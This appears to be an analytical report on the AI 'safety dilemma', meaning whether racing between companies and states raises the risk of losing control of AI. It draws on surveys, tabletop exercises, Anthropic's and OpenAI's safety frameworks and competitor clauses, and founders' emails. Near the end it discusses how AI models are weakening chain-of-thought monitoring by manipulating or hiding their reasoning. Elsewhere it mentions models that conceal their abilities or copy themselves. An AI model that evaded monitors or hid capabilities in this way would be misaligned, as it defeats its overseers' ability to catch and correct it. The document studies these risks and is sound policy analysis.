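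RAND runs a shorter, two-hour exercise in which participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and discuss a crisis that RAND gives them. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year. The participants included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to the safety dilemma, Two Moonshots, after six runs. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI itself and asks the government for support.

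Participants' advice differed according to how they saw the danger. Those who thought falling behind China was worse than any threat to humanity wanted to speed up American AI work or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who expected the first AGI to bring a lasting advantage also favoured more aggressive measures, even if these meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

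This suggests that understanding the risk can change what people recommend, although in many formal models fully informed players race anyway. But the participants were giving advice in a game and lost nothing by recommending restraint. Some may have chosen a policy first and then found a view of the risk to support it. The scenario also presents the Chinese programme as a fact, so it shows how Americans might respond to a race, but not whether they would start one.

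*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in another RAND scenario wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan to be in place before the crisis. These measures would help a government cope with an emergency but would not slow the development of the systems that might cause one.

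Serving officials do take part in such games. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. But in the scenario, criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and officials can handle that crisis well without considering whether their own country is moving too fast on AI.

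### What American security practitioners expect

The most relevant survey of people in and around government comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served or were serving in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and people who had worked in Congress and the intelligence agencies.

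The survey asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the question specified that there would be no way to regain control, which is close to the strict definition. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. The institute's press release misreports the median as the share of respondents who expected the scenario.

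Most respondents saw a serious possibility that AI would escape human control, but their estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. These answers do not fit the lead author's remark, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that respondents were "very confident" this would happen.

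The researchers also asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050, and for the highest probability they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate equal to or above their own limit. These questions come closer to the safety dilemma than most survey questions do, because they set the risk of catastrophe against the benefit of leadership. But the 61% includes people whose estimate only equalled their limit, such as someone who answered 1% to both questions. The comparison also doesn't show whether respondents thought that pursuing leadership raised the risk.

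Misuse by adversaries came far ahead when respondents ranked threats to national security, with 72% placing it in their top three, compared with 39% for humans gradually ceding agency to AI. In written answers, some wanted to win the competition with China, while others preferred arms control even at the expense of capability. As a group, these practitioners pass the first test by naming loss of control, but it is unclear from their answers whether they pass the second by blaming the race for it.

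Their views may not be typical of American officials. The institute invited 350 people through professional contacts and their recommendations, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that this may have favoured people who already considered AI important. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. But the survey closed before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, so respondents were not reacting to that.

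AI researchers in general have given lower estimates, but for a more severe outcome. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, Fortune (2026) reports. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of advanced AI. AI could escape control without killing everyone, so these figures can't be compared directly with the security practitioners' 33%.

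The practitioners also expect AGI soon, with a median date of 2032. In the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues studied, that expectation makes it harder for players to maintain joint restraint, even when they recognise the danger.

### What researchers inside the companies say

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked for frontier developers, four had previously, and most of the others were academics. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

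Researchers at frontier developers reported that colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and that management encouraged this. One was impressed that company leaders were "aware of these worries and talk openly about them". The academics were more sceptical, and some thought that raising the subject could harm their careers. If the company researchers are right, the leaders of at least some frontier developers have heard the argument, and ignorance does not explain their haste well. But these are employees' impressions of their own employers, and leaders who discuss the risks openly may still decide to go faster.

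Competition came up mainly when the interviewers asked whether companies would release AI systems capable of advanced research. In 12 interviews, researchers expected companies to keep such systems to themselves to preserve their advantage, and in 10 they mentioned financial pressure to release them. A startup founder said that companies need to win against each other and that "holding a model back is expensive". Researchers mentioned commercial pressure as a threat to safety in only three interviews. The other 22 researchers did not necessarily reject the idea, because the count covers what people raised in conversation, not answers to a direct question about racing.

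Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only 25 agreed to take part, and those most interested in the subject may have been the most likely to accept. One author alone devised the categories for sorting the answers, and an AI model, Claude, classified some of the answers.

In the interviews, a professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, consider an intelligence explosion far off, and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. This is one professor's second-hand impression, so it cannot establish what Chinese developers think. If they really are this sceptical, they may see little reason to race for superintelligence or to worry about losing control of it.

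### Who has not been asked

Researchers have surveyed AI scientists in large numbers. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, for example, reached more than 4,000. No published survey appears to have put questions about loss of control and racing to the people with most power over the pace of AI:

- the chief executives, directors and senior managers of frontier developers, or a representative sample of their staff
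- members of the US Congress and serving American officers as groups, although the Institute for Security and Technology reached some individuals with experience in Congress or the armed forces
- researchers at Chinese AI companies, Chinese officials and Chinese officers
- Russian officials, officers and AI developers.

The nearest thing to a staff survey on the safety dilemma is run by AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees. It invites staff at six companies to answer anonymously, but its questions are about raising concerns and what discourages people from doing so. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, by late July, that many employees had signed an open letter calling for tools to slow AI development, but the signatures don't show what colleagues who did not sign think.

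A good survey would ask what people would do if their rivals behaved differently, because the answer can change a great deal. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing AI weapons for their country. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them. Five questions would cover most of what remains unknown about company leaders and officials:

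1. How likely is it that, within ten years, AI systems will operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it?
2. How likely would that be if every leading developer spent an extra year on safety?
3. If it happened, how likely is it that your own company or country would have caused it, and how badly would you suffer if a rival had?
4. Would you accept a six-month delay if your rivals did the same, if they did not, and if you could not tell?
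5. How do you think your rivals would answer the fourth question?

A large gap between the first two answers would show that a person thinks racing raises the risk. Someone who would delay only if rivals did too sees a trust dilemma. Someone who would refuse to delay whatever rivals did either sees a prisoner's dilemma or doubts the danger, and the earlier answers would help to tell which. The fifth question could reveal a race that neither side wants, in which both would hold back but each expects the other to refuse.

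The researchers should draw names at random from a complete list, where one exists, and report how many people refused. They should also vary the order of the questions, since a reminder about China just before the question on delay could change the answer. In China and Russia, officials may not feel free to criticise national policy even anonymously. An established remedy is to give half the respondents a list of harmless statements, give the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing anyone's view.

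## What the companies' own safety rules say about competitors

Company leaders have not yet answered survey questions about the dilemma, but several companies have stated in writing when they will slow down. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before training or release continues. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. To write one, a company has to decide in advance whether a rival's weaker safeguards would justify weakening its own.

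Anthropic and OpenAI have both written clauses about competitors into their safety frameworks, and Anthropic has changed its position twice. Other developers have frameworks too, so these clauses can't be taken to represent the whole industry. Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within a few months of Anthropic's first one, according to Anthropic (2026).

### How a safety framework works

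Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the usual parts. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches one threshold when it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and another when it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Before releasing a model that has crossed the weapons threshold, Anthropic has to show that its protections withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that criminals would find the model hard to steal. The research threshold also calls for a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

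Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, determine whether it has reached a threshold. If Anthropic cannot show that a model falls well short of a threshold, it has to act as though the model had crossed it. If the safeguards are not ready, it may use temporary measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If it cannot do that either, it has to withdraw the model, or delete it if the problem is the risk of theft. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw or delete a model.

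Training doesn't stop while the testers work, so the tests have to give early warning. Anthropic (2023) planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the warning signs so that a model that triggered them would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that just missed the warning at one test could have at most four times as much at the next, so it should be tested again before it became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support it, and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin.

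At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. Anthropic consults the Trust on these changes, but the company can still rewrite the rules it must follow.

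OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 as *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that an April 2025 revision reduced the risk levels to two, High and Critical. The revision also added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities, and OpenAI stopped evaluating how persuasive models are. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions about safeguards.

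These rules are voluntary, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Both companies cover their legal duties in separate documents, and a competitor clause in a voluntary framework cannot release them from those duties.

### Anthropic's first answer: a rival is no excuse

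In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety rules. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause. This was sensible, because a company that needs revenue from its next model to pay for its computers will find it hard to stop.

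Under its safety policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI. It could relax its safeguards if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, but not on the grounds that another company had released an equally dangerous model. According to a footnote, this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Suppose that five companies each release a model with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 23%. If one company withdraws its model, the risk falls only to about 19%, so each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. If all five release their models for that reason, the total risk stays at about 23%. In its footnote, Anthropic rejected this reasoning for itself. It came close to passing the third test because it considered that every other company could use the same excuse.

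The policy allowed for one exception, which would not cover competition from an ordinary commercial rival. Anthropic could imagine a "substantial loosening" of its rules in an emergency, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

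### The footnote that reversed it

Thirteen months later, Anthropic changed its position. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary that quotes the old and new wording, reproduces a footnote added in October 2024 about a rival that reaches a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 2.2 kept the footnote. If such a rival seriously endangered the world, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

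In the main text, Anthropic still promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The footnote allowed an exception if a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, even if the rival had not yet done anything dangerous. Anthropic would have to judge this from outside, with little access to the rival's models or plans.

The argument that one more unsafe model adds little danger is stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will give it. Once a careless company has released one, a second adds little, and strict safeguards at Anthropic would mostly inconvenience honest biologists. The argument is weaker for loss of control. If two companies each train a system that might pursue goals of its own, the second system adds a new chance of disaster, even if the first is already running. The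 footnote didn't distinguish between these dangers, and applied equally to the safeguards against weapons and the written case about misaligned goals. RAND's formal model doesn't distinguish between them either, since a second racer adds no danger in it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer promised to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. The Anthropic announcement gave three main reasons:

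- **The tests were ambiguous.** Models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- **Governments had not helped.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence with which to persuade others to act. Policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
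- **The later safeguards were too hard for one company.** A RAND report had judged the highest standard of security for AI models, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

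The third reason is the hardest to answer. A company that promises to meet a standard nobody can meet has promised to stop indefinitely, and Anthropic had never defined what its higher safety levels required. It could have defined them loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it says it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Ambiguous tests, however, are a poor reason for dropping the promise to pause, because the old rules called for caution when it was unclear whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic says it did apply safeguards in such cases, but complains that the uncertain evidence did not persuade anyone else.

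The timing also supports a less generous view. By Anthropic's own account, the situation in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise in anticipation of a disadvantage it had not yet suffered. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. A company that changes a rule just as the rule may begin to constrain it gives outsiders reason to doubt its next rule. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although the model had not reached the threshold that would require one.

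Whether an unconditional pledge was worth keeping depends on whether the companies are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a firm promise to pause would reassure rivals and help end the race, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would encourage rivals to take advantage. Anthropic's argument depends on the companies being in something like a prisoner's dilemma, or on rivals underrating the danger so badly that they act as if they were in one.

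The old policy also had some success as an example to other companies. Anthropic partly credits its "race to the top" for the similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and for the bioweapon filters that some companies adopted. Anthropic is judging its own influence, and the companies may have had other motives. But if the claim is right, a unilateral step changed what rivals did, at least while the burden was small. Anthropic says the cost of the safeguards it activated in May 2025 was reasonable.

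### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, or better ones, and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For the most advanced systems, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its AI is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on its own, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its rivals do not.

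Anthropic also makes promises about competitors for three situations. It promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard whatever its own models can do, but it promises to delay only for models that the policy calls "highly capable":

- **It is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
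- **All its relevant competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

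The first promise resembles the formal model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. The second is a promise of conditional restraint, which suits a trust dilemma. It could even help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that knows Anthropic will match its caution or its haste can't expect to race while Anthropic holds back. The rival has to choose between both companies showing restraint and both racing.

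Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the safety dilemma is sharpest. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the list. In Version 3.1 (April 2026), the company made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Every company has that freedom anyway, and it gives rivals little assurance.

The word "all" also weakens the second promise. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors, each with a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the others. The chance that all five are careful is 59%. If even one is reckless, Anthropic no longer has to match the other four, so a company that becomes more careful cannot count on Anthropic doing the same. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

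In February 2026, Anthropic reversed the default in its safety rules. Previously, its safeguards applied unless a rival proved dangerous. Now it must delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals prove safe. As a result, Anthropic no longer has to be cautious when nobody knows what its rivals are doing.

The definition of "highly capable" determines when the promises to delay take effect. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI plausibly doubles the overall pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. For example, if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would improve about 81-fold at the doubled pace.

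Version 3.4, in July 2026, clarified that the second condition would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic wants the condition to detect the start of runaway recursive self-improvement, which a steady pace does not suggest. The reasoning is coherent, but it means Anthropic could depend heavily on AI to build its next AI before either promise to delay applied.

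One part of the new policy is stricter. Anthropic may still argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, but it must now follow a procedure that the 2024 footnote lacked. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can no longer decide alone, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Where Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies on this argument, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The report must also acknowledge significant risks from Anthropic's own models, even if they add little to the total.

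### OpenAI's clause and the rewrite of 2026

OpenAI added its competitor clause in its April 2025 revision. OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. According to The Decoder's summary, the overall level of risk must also not increase. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew immediate criticism.

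As written, OpenAI's trigger is narrower than Anthropic's was, because it requires a release, not just a rival approaching a threshold. The condition on overall risk is also demanding, since dropping a safeguard adds no risk only if the rival's release has made that safeguard useless. That can happen with misuse, when the dangerous help is already available elsewhere, but it is hard to see how it could happen with a system that might escape control. A strict reading of the clause would allow few changes. But OpenAI decides whether the condition is met, and it would do so while a competitor is taking its customers.

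| Rules | What a rival does | What the company may or must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Releases a dangerous model | Keep its safeguards, to avoid a "race to the bottom" | Exception only for a global emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Reaches or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
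| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Is close behind or ahead, and not demonstrably careful | No duty to delay a highly capable model; would "strongly consider" pausing | Board and trust must approve if the small size of its own added risk is a major argument |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "may adjust our requirements" | Confirm the change, announce it and avoid raising overall risk |

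From April 2025 to February 2026, the second and fourth rules in the table were both in force. A single reckless release by a third company could have triggered both. If Anthropic had then lowered its safeguards, OpenAI would have had a second less careful rival and a stronger case for lowering its own. OpenAI's condition on overall risk would have slowed that sequence, but Anthropic's footnote had no such condition.

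On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the text dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical levels OpenAI had imagined. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, both about what its own systems did or could do: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity.

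The changes Axios lists are stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more computing power for understanding how models reason. None concerns rivals' safeguards, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of the need to prepare for similar development outside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring needs about 20% extra computing. Because the industry is short of chips, tightening the rules was a real expense for OpenAI.

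By November 2026, OpenAI was reviewing safety at each step from research to internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Each review asks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases, and it has held back at least one model. The two risk levels remain in use, since CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports another model in the highest category on 5 November. When OpenAI wrote the competitor clause in 2025, the situation it covered was still mostly hypothetical. Models with such capabilities now exist, so a careless release by a rival would be a practical problem.

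### Two readings of a competitor clause

A competitor clause can be a sign that a company understands the dilemma, since a company that had never considered it would have no reason to write one. Anthropic's current policy states the dilemma more clearly than most official documents. It describes AI systems that might sabotage their makers' work, warns of a race to the bottom, and explains why a careful developer may achieve nothing by stopping alone. This passes the first test and, by linking weaker safety to competition, largely passes the second. OpenAI's categories for models that copy themselves or hide their abilities suggest that it takes loss of control seriously too. But its clause treats a rival's carelessness as a change in circumstances, without saying that competition makes everyone less careful.

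On the other reading, the clause makes the company's safety rules depend on what its competitors do. A safeguard that lapses when a competitor ignores it fails under the pressure it was supposed to resist. Rivals who read the clause also learn that the company will not keep the safeguard for long if they ignore it, which gives them less reason to wait for the company. Anthropic made this argument itself in 2023, before it adopted the clause. The later versions show that following the argument might require large sacrifices, but not that it was wrong.

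Both readings can be true, because a company may understand a race correctly and still speed it up. The wording helps show which reading fits a given case better. An actor that feels trapped should offer to slow down if others do and support binding rules for itself. Anthropic's second promise is such an offer, though heavily qualified, and the company recommends that outside bodies judge the safety of all frontier developers, including itself. OpenAI's clause covers only careless rivals and includes no promise to become stricter if rivals do.

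On the third test, Anthropic's record is mixed. It now has to report the danger from its own models in absolute terms, which goes well beyond blaming others. Yet when it argues that its models add little risk, it compares them with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Some of the danger it treats as unavoidable is a response to its own speed, because its rivals set their pace partly by watching Anthropic, just as it watches them.

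The fourth test is whether a company makes a sacrifice, and a framework can only promise one. Until a company has to stop, it sacrifices nothing by pledging to pause and avoids no sacrifice by withdrawing the pledge. The frameworks do set conditions that outsiders could check, such as whether a rival is careless, whether Anthropic has lost its lead or whether a relaxed safeguard adds no risk. At present, the company that wants to go ahead is the first to judge whether these conditions are met.

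Outside checks on that judgement are still limited. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the reviewers do not assess whether the results were safe. It must submit a Risk Report to full outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review. Reviewers of a Risk Report must have no financial stake in Anthropic and must be approved by the trust, and they may publish their disagreements. They would see Anthropic's evidence about its own models but not its competitors' internal evidence, and judging who is careless in a race requires both.

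## What company leaders and staff say in public, in private and under oath

Lawyers and directors read safety frameworks and most chief executives' speeches before the public does, but they usually don't review founders' emails. A lawsuit by Elon Musk has made many of OpenAI's early emails public. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, and later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its turn towards profit. The case went to trial in 2026.

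These emails deserve more weight than a speech because the founders were writing privately while deciding what to build and who would own it. But they were also trying to persuade one another, and each side in the lawsuit has reason to publicise the emails that help it. OpenAI published some to show that Musk had questioned its nonprofit structure as early as November 2015. Musk now runs a rival developer, xAI, and Altman described the lawsuit as business competition, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

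### The founders' emails

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* presents this line as a sign of worry about Google. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and said the project would support all regulation.

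Altman knew the case for caution. Three months before the email, he had written on his public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Unlike the British planners of 1903, he considered restraint, but he dismissed it in one sentence. Nothing in the email suggests that he had asked whether a new competitor would make Google move faster.

A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also advised Musk that a public letter about regulation should wait until the new project was going, and then be presented as the result of his thinking about what constraints the world needed. He may have wanted to enter the field before regulation restricted it, or he may have judged that people listen more to those who build the technology.

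Musk's main fear was DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. He wrote that it would be bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In July 2017 he forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030, warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and called this perhaps another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed completely. The founders were citing China as a reason to change their plans long before any Chinese company came close to the frontier.

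By September 2017 they were negotiating over a for-profit company in which Musk would have initial control. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, then emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and told him that the proposed structure gave him a path to that kind of control. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not thinking seriously about what success would mean. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

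In these exchanges, the founders worry that the wrong person will control AGI and give far less attention to whether anyone could control it. On the first, narrower worry, Brockman and Sutskever did something the third test requires, since they applied to their own organisation a fear they had until then directed at a rival. But the founders responded to a dangerous race by entering it. That was harmless if a second racer adds no danger, as in RAND's formal model, but it added to the risk they hoped to reduce if a second racer puts pressure on the first.

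Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, so their testimony carries more weight than emails. But they answer only what lawyers ask, and lawyers in a suit about whether OpenAI betrayed its nonprofit purpose have little reason to ask about loss of control. The most relevant passage is in Sutskever's October 2025 deposition. He testified that in the days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He said that Helen Toner, one of the directors, answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. He also said that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic, which he opposed.

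Toner's reply, if Sutskever remembered it correctly, shows that at least one board member took seriously the idea that the mission might require the end of the company. It is weaker evidence about the safety dilemma, because Sutskever's own complaint was about Altman's honesty, not the pace of development.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI had published a version of that idea in its April 2018 charter. The company said it was concerned about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

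Unlike the 2015 email, the charter passes the second test, and it promises a very large sacrifice. In the formal models, a racer that joins the leader removes the pressure that makes the leader cut corners. But the promise applies only if OpenAI is behind and approves of the leading project, and OpenAI's founders started the company because they did not trust the leader at the time. The clause also does not help against a careless rival, or when two companies are level and each thinks it is the more responsible one.

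In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention loss of control or competition, so someone who worried only about engineered pathogens could have signed it. It therefore doesn't prove that company leaders understand the danger, although people often cite it as proof.

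In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. He launched xAI the same year.

### The employees' letter

More than 1,300 people from frontier companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP summarises their three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, automating it would pose serious risks, and building the option to "pace" it would be a good response. The signatories wanted the US government to build that option through international coordination. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that they wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

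Some signatories added stronger warnings of their own. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordination to slow the race. His colleague Alex Zhao thought that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks, a fear that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share.

The letter was a mild protest against management. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, so signing it carried little risk, at least at OpenAI. The letter is better evidence that employees and executives agree on the problem than that employees would accept a loss. It asks for a way to slow AI development to be available, and someone can want that while opposing its use this year.

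### Pachocki's account of the bind

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the reasons for alarm in much more technical detail in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and worries that no one is prepared for the consequences.

Much of his concern is about monitoring. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI rewards the model for its results and tries not to train it on what the steps contain, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Staff can then read the steps to see how the model reached a decision. OpenAI relies on this monitoring because it has no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training.

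Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, much of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing anything out. If he is right, a company that hurries is weakening one of the methods it would use to judge when to stop.

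He thinks the strongest argument for speed is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop hostile agents. He accepts this and makes defence a priority for OpenAI, but adds that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

OpenAI's chief scientist writes that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier, but he adds that he doesn't mean greatly accelerating such research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. He wants mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Until they exist, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

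This passes the first two tests and much of the third, since "no company" includes his own. The same day, OpenAI published a report on how far it had automated its research. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, and that several teams no longer held office hours to help researchers with problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

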